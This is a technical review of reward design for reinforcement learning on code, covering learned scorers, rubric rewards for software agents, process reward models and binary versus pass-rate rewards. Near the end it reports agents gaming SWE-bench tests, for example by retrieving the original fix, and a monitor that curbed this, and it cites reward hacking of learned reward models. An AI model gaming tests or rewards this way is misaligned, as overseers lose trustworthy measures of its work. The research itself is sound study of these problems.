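*Reasoning Through Execution* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents Outcome-Refining Process Supervision (ORPS), which combines measured properties with correctness. ORPS guides a search for a better program without training the policy. A language model proposes several strategies and writes a program for each, and the system runs and profiles the programs. The model then uses the results to criticise and grade each attempt. The search has five rounds, and the three best attempts from each round carry over to the next.

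The score of an attempt is

0.5 × the model's own grade + 0.5 × a weighted sum of measurements.

Besides correctness, the measurements include running time, counts of processor instructions and page faults (a sign of inefficient memory use), code length, the size of the parsed program, cyclomatic complexity and cognitive complexity. Cognitive complexity uses nesting and control flow to estimate how hard the code is to understand.

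Yu and colleagues tested ORPS on LBPP, a set of 162 difficult problems, using the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder and tests the model wrote itself. ORPS solved 59.9% of the problems, against 53.1% for picking the best of several independent programs and 40.1% for a single attempt with step-by-step reasoning. Its programs took 84% of the reference solutions' running time, compared with 118% for the best-of-several method.

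When a further experiment rewarded one measurement at a time, that measurement improved greatly and the others deteriorated. Minimising cyclomatic complexity, for example, could discourage the loops and conditions that a faster algorithm needs, while rewarding speed alone often produced redundant or obscure code. Rewarding a single crude measurement distorted the results even though the search involved no training, which would have let the policy adapt to the weights over thousands of updates.

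### Learning criteria from pairs of programs

No published study appears to have trained a scorer on exactly these four properties and then tested it in reinforcement learning. The closest work uses broader criteria or criteria written for a single task.

*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026), the largest open effort of the first sort, trained reward models on five criteria: functional correctness, execution efficiency, memory efficiency, readability and maintainability, and security. Of the four properties discussed above, only running time has its own criterion. Imports, signatures and edge cases fall under functional correctness, so a low score there could come from any of them.

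People can more easily say which of two programs is faster than whether one deserves 0.6 or 0.7 for efficiency. Themis therefore learns from more than 350,000 pairs of programs in eight programming languages, with one program in each pair better than the other. Many pairs come from GitHub and consist of a file before and after a change to that file alone. Classifiers picked out changes that seemed to serve one criterion, and several language models had to assign each change the same purpose. Other pairs come from programming contests and from model-written programs with bugs deliberately added.

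The scorer receives the task, one program and usually a statement of the criterion, and returns a single number. For each pair, training minimises

−log σ(score of the better program − score of the worse program),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A difference of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance that the first program is the better one, and a difference of 1 to about 73%. Two further terms preserve the model's ability to write good code and keep the scores from drifting far from zero. Only differences between scores have a meaning here, so a score of 2 doesn't show how much of the program is finished.

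Paul and colleagues built a benchmark of about 8,900 pairs of programs and counted how often each reward model scored the better one higher. Random guessing would pick the better program 50% of the time.

| Criterion | AceCodeRM-32B | Athene-RM-70B | Themis, 0.6B | Themis, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | 74% | 88% | 77% | 94% |
| Execution efficiency | 58% | 67% | 80% | 85% |
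| Memory efficiency | 40% | 77% | 87% | 95% |
| Readability and maintainability | 46% | 75% | 79% | 88% |
| Security | 50% | 78% | 88% | 95% |

The paper concludes that existing reward models are largely unusable for efficiency and security and often score no better than chance. This is true of AceCodeRM-32B, a code-specific model, and many of the others, but it understates the best. Athene-RM-70B, a general-purpose model with the highest average among the existing ones, scores well above chance on security and modestly above it on execution efficiency. The comparison also favours Themis, because the same procedure for collecting GitHub changes supplied much of both its training data and the benchmark, though from different repositories and dates.

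Training a scorer to judge correctness doesn't by itself teach it to judge efficiency well. When Paul and colleagues trained the eight-billion-parameter version on correctness pairs alone, it reached 90% on correctness but only 59% on execution efficiency. The version trained on all five criteria reached 92% on correctness and 84% on efficiency. A model made by training a separate model for each criterion and merging their weights averaged only 77%, against 90% for the version trained on all five, probably because the separate models had learned scores on different scales.

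Among programs that pass most but not all of their tests, only the larger Themis models and a few other reward models could distinguish degrees of partial correctness. The benchmark has just 37 pairs that test this, so the finding is tentative. In another test, the 32-billion-parameter model ranked 40 solutions to each contest problem, and its rankings had a correlation of about 0.5 with the test results. That is useful for finding a correct program near the top of a list, but it leaves many failed programs in the wrong order. Paul and colleagues did not train a policy with these scores.

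Some scorers write out a judgement instead of returning a number directly. In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) train a scorer that writes criteria for each task and grades one response at a time. It too learns from pairs of responses, grading each response several times. A grade for the better response earns a reward if it exceeds the worse response's average grade, so nobody has to supply the correct grade. They used the scorer to train policies for instruction following and mathematics, but not for code. On Paul and colleagues' benchmark, scorers that write judgements generally did poorly, partly because they use few distinct grades and so cannot separate similar programs.

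### Progress on a scale from 0 to 1

A simpler method is to ask a language model how far a program has got and to describe what certain grades mean. Ambati, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic Students*, used such an anchored scale to follow a small model as it questioned a larger one about a programming task. The judge, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, also received a correct solution for reference. Its instructions defined five points:

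| Grade | State of the program |
|---|---|
| 0 | Wrong throughout, unrelated, or does not compile |
| 0.25 | Some structure or variables in place, but no core logic |
| 0.5 | Main idea partly right, with important parts missing or wrong |
| 0.75 | Mostly correct, with minor mistakes, syntax errors or missing edge cases |
| 1 | Correct, and would pass every test |

The judge could use values in between. It was to ignore style, and to overlook small syntax errors if the intention was clear.

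On a plain reading of this scale, attempt A deserves about 0.75 and attempt D deserves 0, a difference that doesn't show in the pass rate. But B also fits the description at 0.75, even though it misses edge cases. C fits none of the scale's descriptions well, because its only fault is that it runs too slowly. The scale therefore separates the empty program from the serious attempts more reliably than it ranks the serious attempts. The reference solution helps the judge, but it could also lead the judge to mark down a sound program that takes a different approach. Ambati and colleagues used the grades to measure progress, and trained their models on actual success rates.

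### Rubrics for software agents

A general scale doesn't help much in grading a repair in a large repository, where progress might mean opening the right file. Yao and colleagues instruct the model writing a rubric to name concrete evidence, such as changed files, functions or edge cases, and to avoid vague criteria such as "correctness" or "thoroughness".

Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, generate a separate rubric for every issue. Each criterion consists of a rule in ordinary language, a target such as a file or function, and a weight. An invented example might be the rule "change how the reader treats an empty file", with the target load() and the weight 0.4. Criteria fall under four headings:

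- where the agent should look
- what kind of edit it should make
- whether it works in a sensible order, without repeating useless checks
- whether it stays within a reasonable number of steps

The scorer learns from pairs of runs on the same issue, with the same loss as Themis. In some pairs one run passed the tests and the other failed. In others both were plausible, and a language model applying the rubric chose the better one. Han and colleagues call the result a process reward model, but it grades each run only after it has finished, which makes it an outcome reward model in the usual sense. Its score s, between 0 and 1, enters the reward as follows:

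- if the run fails the tests: (1 − γ) × s
- if the run passes: γ + (1 − γ) × s

The constant γ lies between 0.5 and 1. With γ = 0.7, failed runs earn between 0 and 0.3 and successful ones between 0.7 and 1. A failed run never earns more than a successful one, but the rubric still ranks the runs within each group.

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses one rubric for all issues, with four equally weighted criteria: following a prescribed workflow, gaining useful information, planning on the basis of earlier findings, and avoiding errors and unproductive loops. At each step the agent proposes several actions, a language model grades them from 0 to 4 on each criterion, and the agent carries out the best. A variant compares stretches of five or seven steps instead. The method trains the policy to imitate only runs that pass every test. The rubric therefore determines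 which successful runs the policy learns from, and failed runs contribute nothing to training, however close they came to passing. The paper leaves using the rubric as a reward in reinforcement learning to future work.

Both teams compared their method with training that used tests alone. The figures are the shares of SWE-bench Verified that the policy solved.

| Study and policy | Before this training | Tests only | Tests and rubric |
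|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, 4B | 37.8% | 36.2% | 38.9% |
| Han and colleagues, 30B | 59.2% | 61.1% | 63.5% |
| Huang and colleagues, 36B | 28.0% | 36.6% | 39.3–42.6% |
| Huang and colleagues, stronger 36B | 48.0% | 46.8% | 50.6% |

Models trained with the rubric scored higher in every comparison, but most of the margins are small. A single score on 500 tasks has a standard error of about two percentage points, and Han and colleagues' gains over tests alone are 2.7 and 2.4 points. Much of the gain for their smaller model comes from the fact that training on tests alone made it worse. Training with the rubric raised that model only 1.1 points above its starting score. The rubric-trained models also used about 10% less text per issue, as one would expect when the rubric rewards economy.

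Huang and colleagues report the larger gain, 6.0 points, when the judge chose among five actions at each step. But their judge saw the correct patch, so it could steer the agent towards the right file as well as towards good habits, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. At least with that help, a judge need not be a better programmer than the policy. The judge in this study solved 43% of the benchmark itself and still improved a policy that started at 48%.

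A rubric also needs a judge that applies it strictly, and *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) found that an untrained model did not. The project trained a judge on past agent runs in which people had marked each violation of a rubric covering diagnosis, checking after the repair, and general strategy. The judge's own reward is the share of real violations it finds, minus a fixed penalty for each false one. The penalty is needed because false reports would punish the policy for legitimate exploration. If people marked four violations and the judge reports three of them plus one that isn't there, it earns 0.75 minus the penalty.

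There is less evidence from reinforcement learning on single programs than on agents, and it is less favourable. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 12,000 programming problems, each with its own rubric. One version applied the rubric to the whole attempt, and another assigned the criteria to individual steps. The step-wise version scored 0.2 to 1.5 points higher on all four benchmarks. The whole-attempt version failed to beat training on tests alone on two of them, MBPP+ (MBPP with more tests) and TACO (a collection of algorithmic problems).

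## The view that dense learned rewards speed up and steady training

Most teams that train scorers on partial progress want to use them in the training loop, and expect that grading every attempt will make learning faster and less erratic. A binary reward gives no credit for what a failed attempt got right. If a scorer graded attempt A, which lacks only an import, well above the empty attempt D, the model could learn from a group in which every attempt fails.

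### The argument from long tasks

The case for dense rewards gets stronger as tasks get longer. An agent may take a hundred steps to repair a bug and then receive a single pass or fail. A failure counts against every step of the run, even the one that found the right file. Such errors average out over many runs, because runs that pass find the right file more often. But longer runs have more steps per result, so training needs more runs to tell the useful steps from the rest. A reliable scorer could identify the step where a run went wrong from that run alone.

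Han and colleagues add that test-based rewards are the same for all successful runs. An agent that repairs a bug in 20 steps earns as much as one that takes 200 because it keeps reopening the same files, so nothing discourages wasted steps. Tests that pass or fail at random also create differences between attempts that are only noise.

*SWE-Master* gives an idea of how much a binary reward can miss. Some agents earned nothing because their budget ran out before they submitted a patch. When the project tested those patches, about 24.3% solved the issue. The project addressed this with a rule rather than a learned reward model. The system now submits whatever patch exists when the budget runs out and adjusts the reward for such runs.

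The clearest evidence that partial credit can help when training stalls comes from outside programming. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model initially had a 3.9% chance of reaching the right answer. Training with a reward for the right answer alone raised this to 10.2%. In a second run, a language model graded the working, giving credit for each of five parts of the reference solution and much more credit for the later parts. The model trained this way reached 92.2%, often by combining the parts differently from the reference solution.

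The judge in this experiment had an exact list of milestones for one problem, which no scorer has for thousands of programming tasks. Even with that list, a version of the model that Clay and colleagues had first trained away from the right answer never solved the problem, though its average reward climbed to about 0.6. In a simpler task, reproducing a film quotation, a reward for near matches got a weak model to start learning. A model that already knew the quotation did worse with that reward than with one for exact matches, probably because near matches received almost the same reward as exact ones.

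### Dai and colleagues' training experiment

Dai and colleagues ran the fullest test on code, using a PRM that learns from sampled completions whether a partial program can still succeed. They trained two models of about seven billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B and Doubao-Lite, with PPO on a mixed set of prompts that included about 30,000 programming problems. The baseline received a binary reward on these problems. A second run also used the PRM as a dense reward, adding a small reward at the end of each line based on the PRM's score. A third used the PRM only to initialise PPO's value function, and a fourth used it in both ways. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

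| Policy and use of the PRM | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 73.8 | 62.4 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, dense reward | 76.0 | 63.4 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, value function | 75.4 | 63.1 | 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both | 74.3 | 65.4 | 30.1 |
| Doubao-Lite, none | 65.1 | 61.9 | 28.2 |
| Doubao-Lite, dense reward | 70.0 | 62.1 | 28.9 |
| Doubao-Lite, value function | 69.8 | 63.3 | 28.2 |
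| Doubao-Lite, both | 70.9 | 63.8 | 29.8 |

Of the 18 scores with the PRM, 17 are above the baseline and one equals it. The gains are small but not trivial. Qwen2.5-7B solved 24.9% of LiveCodeBench before any reinforcement learning. Training on tests added 2.6 points, and the PRM added another 2.6.

The 18 scores are not fully independent, because they come from six training runs, and the three runs for each model share one baseline run. If a baseline run happened to score badly, every use of the PRM with that model would look good. The LiveCodeBench result for Doubao-Lite is also weaker evidence because Dai and colleagues chose the training data for its PRM by comparing results on LiveCodeBench itself.

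With the PRM used in both ways, Qwen2.5-7B improved mainly on the easy problems in LiveCodeBench, from 60.9% to 66.3%, and Doubao-Lite on the medium ones, from 7.2% to 12.0%. On the hard problems, where the argument gives the most reason to expect gains, neither model's score moved by more than 0.3 points, and both still solved fewer than 2%. Those problems may be too hard for models of this size, whatever the reward.

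Two other findings fit the optimistic view better. In the first, Dai and colleagues gave each Doubao-Lite policy up to 30 tries at the training problems, and the policy trained with both uses of the PRM had a solve rate nearly 4% higher than the baseline's. Greater consistency on problems the policy could already solve would have added little at 30 tries, so the PRM seems to have helped it solve problems it otherwise couldn't. But these were training problems, and the PRM had learned from test results on the same ones.

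The second finding is that the PRM helped when answers were longer than 100 tokens, or very roughly ten lines of code. On shorter answers it made no difference or did slight harm, perhaps because a PRM on a short program is little more than a biased outcome reward model. This supports the argument from long tasks, but answer length depends on the policy, so the two policies' long answers may not be to the same problems. An answer of 100 tokens is also very short compared with an agent's run of 60 turns.

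### Starting the value function from the scorer

In one simple form, with lines as steps, PPO uses the predictions of its value function to compute

advantage of a line = reward paid at that line + value predicted after it − value predicted before it.

In the earlier five-line program, line 4 made success impossible. Suppose a good value function predicts 0.6 up to line 3 and 0 from line 4 on. Line 4 then gets an advantage of −0.6 and the other lines get 0, so the penalty falls on the mistake. An untrained value function might predict 0.5 everywhere. Then lines 1 to 4 get 0, and the last line, a harmless "return None", gets the whole penalty of −0.5 when the tests fail.

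Value initialisation starts the value function with the weights of the PRM, which has already learned to make similar predictions. The value function then keeps learning from actual results, so training can correct mistakes inherited from the PRM. The dense reward, by contrast, is based on the PRM's grades throughout training, even when those grades are wrong.

On Qwen2.5-7B, value initialisation alone added 2.1 points on LiveCodeBench, while the dense reward alone added only 1.0. Much of the PRM's benefit may have come from helping PPO judge which lines deserved credit for the test result, rather than from the extra reward. If so, a developer could get much of that benefit without giving the policy a learned reward to exploit. However, the dense reward did better in four of the table's six comparisons, and the average gains over all six were almost equal, at 1.75 points for value initialisation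 and 1.67 for the dense reward. It is safer to conclude that value initialisation did about as well, with less exposure to the PRM's errors. GRPO has no value function, so this option is available only with PPO and similar algorithms.

Some of the gain may not come from the line-level labels. Dai and colleagues built the PRM from the value function of their finished baseline run and then trained it further on the labels, so the new runs inherited a value function that had already been through a whole training run. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a study of training models to summarise text, suggests that such a head start helps by itself. It initialises the value function from an outcome reward model and notes that this can greatly improve the first updates.

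In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), the same choice harmed training on long chains of reasoning, and the policy's outputs became shorter and shorter. The reward model had learned to grade only complete answers, and it gave low scores to unfinished text. The earliest tokens got the lowest scores, so they seemed to turn out better than predicted, and training favoured them over later ones. The remedy, which *VAPO* (2025) also uses, is value pretraining. It holds the policy fixed, samples many answers, and trains the value function on their actual results until its predictions are accurate.

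Value pretraining needs no labels on partial programs. Dai and colleagues do not report a run that started from the baseline's value function without the training on line labels. Such a run would have shown how much the labels contributed.

Their comparison also omits the computation used for labelling. For Qwen2.5-7B they labelled about 600,000 programs, which at four or five cuts each could take up to 50 or 60 million endings. Endings that passed early made the true number lower, perhaps much lower. The baseline's entire training run, about 300 steps with a batch size of 4,096, used about 1.2 million attempts. The runs with the PRM therefore probably used several times as much sampling as the baseline, and a baseline with the same budget might have closed some of the gap.

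### PRLCoder against outcome training

Ye and colleagues trained a PRM on altered versions of correct programs. Their method, PRLCoder, used PPO to train the 770-million-parameter CodeT5+ on 400 MBPP tasks, using the PRM's line grades as the reward, without test results. The comparison included two outcome reward models, one trained on the PRM's dataset and the other on a teacher model's rankings of programs, and two methods that use test results, *CodeRL* and PPOCoder. The table gives the percentage of 100 held-out tasks solved within a given number of tries. The last column covers only the tasks with the longest reference solutions.

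| Training | 1 try | 10 tries | 80 tries | 80 tries, longest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 18.0 | 41.6 | 60.3 | 50.0 |
| Outcome model, same dataset | 20.1 | 39.7 | 57.9 | 51.2 |
| Outcome model, rankings | 18.2 | 41.9 | 62.0 | 52.8 |
| *CodeRL* | 18.1 | 42.0 | 61.0 | 52.6 |
| PPOCoder | 18.5 | 42.4 | 61.9 | 53.4 |
| PRLCoder | 18.7 | 43.0 | 63.8 | 59.6 |

With one try, the outcome model trained on the same dataset does better than PRLCoder and every other method, although it does worst with 10 or 80. PRLCoder leads by 1.8 points with 80 tries. Its lead is larger on tasks with long solutions, at 6.2 points. This fits the length effect that Dai and colleagues found, but those tasks are only part of a small test set. On HumanEval, which was not used in training, PRLCoder solved 13.6% of tasks with one try and the best outcome method solved 13.2%.

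Much of this gain may not require reinforcement learning. When Ye and colleagues used the PRM only to select programs for further supervised training, the policy solved 62.2% of problems within 80 tries, which achieved a little over half of the full improvement. They acknowledge that the PRM and the test-based methods learned from different data, which makes it hard to attribute the difference to line-by-line grading.

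### Dense rewards for software agents

*FLARE* tests the view on longer tasks by comparing two agents trained from the same starting model, with the same data and number of rollouts. One agent's reward was pass or fail alone, while the other's also included step grades from FLARE's scorer. The figures are the percentages of tasks solved on four benchmarks of software repair and related work.

| Benchmark | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
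|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 57.40 | 60.20 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 27.63 | 31.60 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 42.00 | 44.67 |
| SWE-Compass | 24.05 | 28.50 |
| Average | 37.77 | 41.24 |

The average gain is 3.5 points, or 9.19% of the score with the sparse reward. Scores rose on all four benchmarks, and the relative gains were largest on the two where the agent solved the fewest tasks, as the argument from sparse rewards predicts. But there is again only one reported result for each reward, and the labelling cost is not counted.

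The experiment also does not test credit for individual steps, although the scorer grades every one. *FLARE* converts each grade into a positive or negative number, with larger penalties for critical errors and for errors that recur. It then averages these numbers over the run, adds the average to the pass-or-fail reward, and computes one advantage that all tokens share. If an agent finds the right file at step 5 and misreads a test result at step 30, the update pushes both steps in the same direction. The improvement came from a finer score for the whole run, similar to the rubric score that Han and colleagues give to finished runs. Training with a separate advantage for each step might do better or worse.

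Yao and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled comparison, training Qwen 3.5 9B with a judge's rubric scores for the first 40 turns of each run. They split SWE-bench Verified three times into 250 training, 50 validation and 200 test tasks, and trained a policy on each split.

| Reward and part of the run updated | Solved, average of three splits |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 44.5% |
| Tests, whole run | 49.7% |
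| Tests, first 40 turns | 49.8% |
| Rubric scores, first 40 turns | 51.6% |

The third row is a control for the fourth. Both update the same part of each run, so the 1.8-point difference between them comes from the reward rather than from the shorter runs. Restricting the updates to 40 turns did no harm. Yao and colleagues suggest this is because the policy was less certain of its next token in the first 40 turns than in the next 40, so more of the real choices came early.

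In the same experiment, the tests gave every run the same reward in 34.3% of groups, so training had to discard those groups. The judge left only 9.9% unranked. Together with the shorter runs, this cut the text that the policy and judge processed during training by 52.7%. That figure excludes the earlier runs needed to write the rubrics and the work GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, did to write them from known test results. The setting also favours a dense reward because it has only 250 tasks. Training on tests reached its best validation score within 256 steps and then levelled off, and a developer with thousands of tasks might see a smaller difference.

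### When no attempt comes close

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes training on code repair with a language model, gpt-oss-120b, as the scorer, because most of the tasks lacked an environment for running tests. The policy made 16 attempts per task. Tasks on which no attempt scored above 0.5 made training less stable and less effective, even though a scorer should be most useful when every attempt fails. The project therefore excluded those tasks from the updates. The policy's score on SWE-bench Verified then rose from 41.9% to 44.3% in one agent setup and from 49.8% to 50.8% in another.

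Group comparison probably explains this. If four failed attempts receive grades of 0.08, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.12 that differ only through noise, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation of 0.014 and gives the last attempt an advantage of +1.41. If two of the four had passed their tests, each passing attempt would have got only +1. A scorer's small errors therefore affect training most when none of the attempts is good. The judge here was a general model not trained to measure partial progress, so a specialised scorer might do better. Yao and colleagues guard against the same problem by letting their judge abstain and by dropping groups whose scores are too close together.

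### Was training steadier?

The evidence that dense rewards steady training is weaker than the evidence that they raise final scores. Steadier training should mean that runs with different random seeds end close together, or that fewer of them collapse. Dai and colleagues show one training curve per setting, smoothed with a moving average, which hides fluctuations. The curves show that policies trained with the dense reward solve more problems during training, which is evidence about speed rather than steadiness.

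Ye and colleagues infer stability from the training loss, which settled faster and fluctuated less for PRLCoder than for two outcome-based methods. In PPO, the loss depends partly on the size and spread of the rewards, so a reward model that scores everything similarly could produce a smooth loss while barely improving the policy.

Han and colleagues come closest to measuring this. They plot run-to-run variation as shaded bands around their training curves and report less variation with the rubric reward than with tests alone, especially for the larger model. They also find the largest gains on the longest tasks, but that comparison covers their whole system, including better training data and a guided search at test time, so it doesn't isolate the reward's contribution.

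Running more seeds would settle the matter, and it can be feasible. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) ran three seeds for every dataset it compared. Each run took 168 to 401 GPU-hours, or about one to two days on one eight-GPU machine.

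## The view that only fully correct code should be rewarded

Under binary reward, a group in which every attempt fails leaves the policy unchanged. Researchers who favour dense rewards consider such a group wasted, but supporters of binary reward consider it harmless, because no update is better than one in the wrong direction. In their view, a denser signal helps only if it points towards correct programs, and the available measures of partial progress often don't.

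### DeepSeek-R1's reasons

DeepSeek-AI's refusal to use learned reward models for code covered outcome models and PRMs alike. In a list of unsuccessful attempts, *DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025, gives three reasons for dropping PRMs:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to determine whether a step is correct. Labels from models may be poor, and people can't label enough steps.
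- A learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking and then needs retraining.

The first two reasons apply less to code, because lines and functions are ready-made steps and tests can label a prefix once a model has completed it, as in Dai and colleagues' method. The third applies fully. DeepSeek-AI consider PRMs good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but found the benefit in training too small to justify the extra computation. They add that their failure doesn't prove the approach can't work. Their explanation includes no measurements, so it is expert testimony rather than experimental evidence.

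The results of rule-based rewards are better documented. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained with these rewards and no worked examples, solved 50.0% of LiveCodeBench, including 17% of the hard problems. DeepSeek-V3, trained differently from the same base model, solved 36.2%. However, that base model has 671 billion parameters. When DeepSeek-AI tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, scores on the AIME mathematics competition did not improve meaningfully. Rule-based rewards may therefore not work on the small models used in most experiments with learned scorers.

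### What developers of large models reward

Several 2026 reports from developers of large open-weight models describe all-or-nothing rewards for code. Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) describes binary rewards for mathematics, science, code and reasoning with tools. In *SWE-Universe* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team used the pass-or-fail result of a test script as the reward, and training raised Qwen3-30B-A3B from about 32% to a peak of 42.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual. *CodeMidas* (2026) describes training Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 on 5,545 coding tasks with a binary reward. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which covers a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, uses test cases and rule-based checks for tasks that are easy to verify and reserves a learned grader with rubrics for those that are hard to verify.

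These projects deal with sparse rewards in other ways. The Qwen team removed tasks that were too hard or too easy for the starting model. Z.ai and the *CodeMidas* project made 32 attempts per task, which makes it less likely that every attempt in a group fails. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes discarding every group in which all attempts pass or all fail.

Hints are another way to learn from near misses without rewarding failure. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes giving agents hints about what to inspect or verify, but not the solution. The hints raised the success rate on tasks the agents had never solved to roughly 20%. The project then regenerated each successful run without the hints and kept it as a training example only if it still passed verification.

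KAT-Coder's reinforcement learning is an exception to the all-or-nothing pattern. Its main reward is the test result, but failed attempts earn partial credit for the share of tests they pass.

Xiaomi uses a learned grader for code, but mainly to distinguish between attempts that have already passed. The grader compares the solutions in a group, and training favours the better and shorter ones. This makes the reward denser among correct programs, where a wrong grade does less damage because every candidate works. Grading took 12.7% of the training cost for the larger version of *MiMo-V2.6*, which has about a trillion parameters. That model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark for software agents, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during training. In 2025, Xiaomi's first MiMo model instead received partial credit for tests, weighted by difficulty.

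A developer's choice of recipe doesn't show what another reward would have achieved. Binary reward also needs protection against cheating. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), also by the Qwen team, describes test results as the reward widely considered most reliable for software tasks, yet agents still found ways to cheat, such as retrieving the original fix. On three versions of SWE-bench, agents solved 28.57% of all tasks by cheating and 40.22% honestly. After the team added a filter for faulty tasks and a monitor for agents' behaviour, the share solved by cheating fell to 0.56% and the share solved honestly rose to 60.53%.

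*The Verification Horizon* also reports that tasks a policy never solved were much more likely to have unclear instructions or mismatched tests. This strengthens the case against partial credit, which would train the policy to pass more of the faulty tests on an impossible task, whereas binary reward produces no update.

### A direct comparison with pass-rate reward

Li and colleagues, at Nanjing University, compared binary and pass-rate reward while holding everything else fixed. They trained three models with four to seven billion parameters on 3,521 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset. Each run had 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 attempts per problem, which is about 14 passes through the training problems.

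The team mainly used GRPO. For one model, they repeated the comparison with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which subtracts the average reward of the other attempts in the group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives results on 403 held-out problems. Pass@1 is the percentage of problems solved with one attempt, and pass@16 is the percentage solved by at least one of 16 attempts.

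| Policy and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

In the main setting (first row), pass-rate reward was clearly ahead early in training, but it ended with pass@1 only 0.3 points higher and pass@16 2.0 points lower. The early advantage was smaller with RLOO. Partial credit thus sped up some early training but did not raise the final score.

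The evidence that pass-rate reward does harm is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't help. Binary reward has the higher pass@16 in all four rows, but each row compares only one run per reward. In the main setting, 15 test problems were solved only with binary reward and 8 only with pass-rate reward. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five.

The two policies in the main setting also solved nearly the same training problems. Both solved 2,650 and both failed 774, so they agreed on 97%. Of the other 97 problems, one policy solved 52 and the other solved 45. Pass-rate reward did not noticeably reduce the number of unsolved problems, though it should have if partial credit helped the policy solve problems that it can't solve with binary reward.

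Two refinements did no better. One gave harder tests more weight, estimating difficulty from the pass rates of three models of different strength, and reached 40.4 on pass@1 and 55.3 on pass@16. The other used pass-rate reward for the first 256 updates and binary reward for the rest, and reached 40.6 and 57.8, almost the same as binary reward alone. Li and colleagues based the weighted version on Xiaomi's 2025 method, but Xiaomi had not published all the details, so their version may not match the original.

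The pass-rate reward was fine-grained enough to be useful. Among groups with any variation, 77.5% contained at least three different rewards, and 47.2% of attempts in those groups had a pass rate strictly between 0 and 1. The question is therefore which direction this dense signal pushed training.

### The advantages in the second-largest example

The four attempts from the earlier example show how a dense reward can push training in the wrong direction. Their pass rates are 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.425 and a standard deviation of about 0.249. GRPO therefore gives attempt A an advantage of (0.2 − 0.425) / 0.249, or about −0.90.

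| Attempt | Pass rate | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −0.90 | −0.30 | One import line |
| B | 0.5 | +0.30 | +0.10 | Removal of duplicates and a length check |
| C | 0.8 | +1.51 | +0.50 | A faster method |
| D | 0.2 | −0.90 | −0.30 | The whole program |

A and D have the same negative advantage, so the update discourages both equally, although A lacks one line and D always returns None. The update favours C most, so the policy becomes more likely to use the quadratic method. Binary reward would not change the policy's tendency to write programs like A.

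RLOO ranks the attempts in the same order, but its advantages are a third as large. Li and colleagues suggest that dividing by the standard deviation may explain why GRPO progresses faster early in training, when few attempts pass every test. The division enlarges mistakes as well as useful differences.

### Do the updates point towards a correct program?

One bad group proves little, since errors could average out. Li and colleagues therefore measured the direction of the updates on 392 tasks. They used a policy from early in a pass-rate training run and chose tasks on which all its attempts had failed. For each task, the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 supplied a reference program that passed every test. The measurement, called a gradient probe, works as follows:

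1. Compute the log-probability that the policy assigns to the reference program.
2. Apply one small GRPO update, using only the failed attempts and their pass rates.
3. Compute the log-probability of the reference program again.

change = log-probability after the update − log-probability before it.

A positive change means the update made a correct program more likely. On most tasks the change was close to zero. With either kind of reward, it became noticeably more positive when the team added a passing program to the group. The team then applied the update from each attempt separately and plotted the results for 20 random tasks. In many groups, some attempts made the reference program more likely and others made it less likely, so their effects largely cancelled out.

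The probe can miss progress, because most tasks have many correct programs and an update could move the policy towards one that looks nothing like the reference. The comparison with an added passing program also favours that program, because it was a rewritten version of the reference. A tiny change per update could also add up over hundreds of updates, though the final scores suggest that it didn't add up to much.

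To find out why the effects cancelled out, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare every failed attempt with the reference program. They counted an attempt as fixable if it was close to the reference and needed only a small repair, and as a dead end if it used a different core algorithm, relied on tricks that happened to suit the tests, or was too slow. Of the 392 tasks, 318 had at least one attempt of each kind.

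- In 116 of those 318 tasks (36.5%), the best-scoring dead end passed more tests than the best-scoring fixable attempt.
- In 225 of all 392 tasks (57%), at least one dead end had a positive advantage while at least one fixable attempt had a negative one.

The second-largest example has both faults. C is a dead end by these criteria because it is too slow, yet it outscores both fixable attempts, A and B. C also has a positive advantage, while A has a negative one. In the paper's own example, the task is to compute, for each number in a grid, the product of all the others. One program multiplied the whole grid into one huge number and then divided, and it passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Its advantage was higher than that of a flawed program that was more useful as a starting point.

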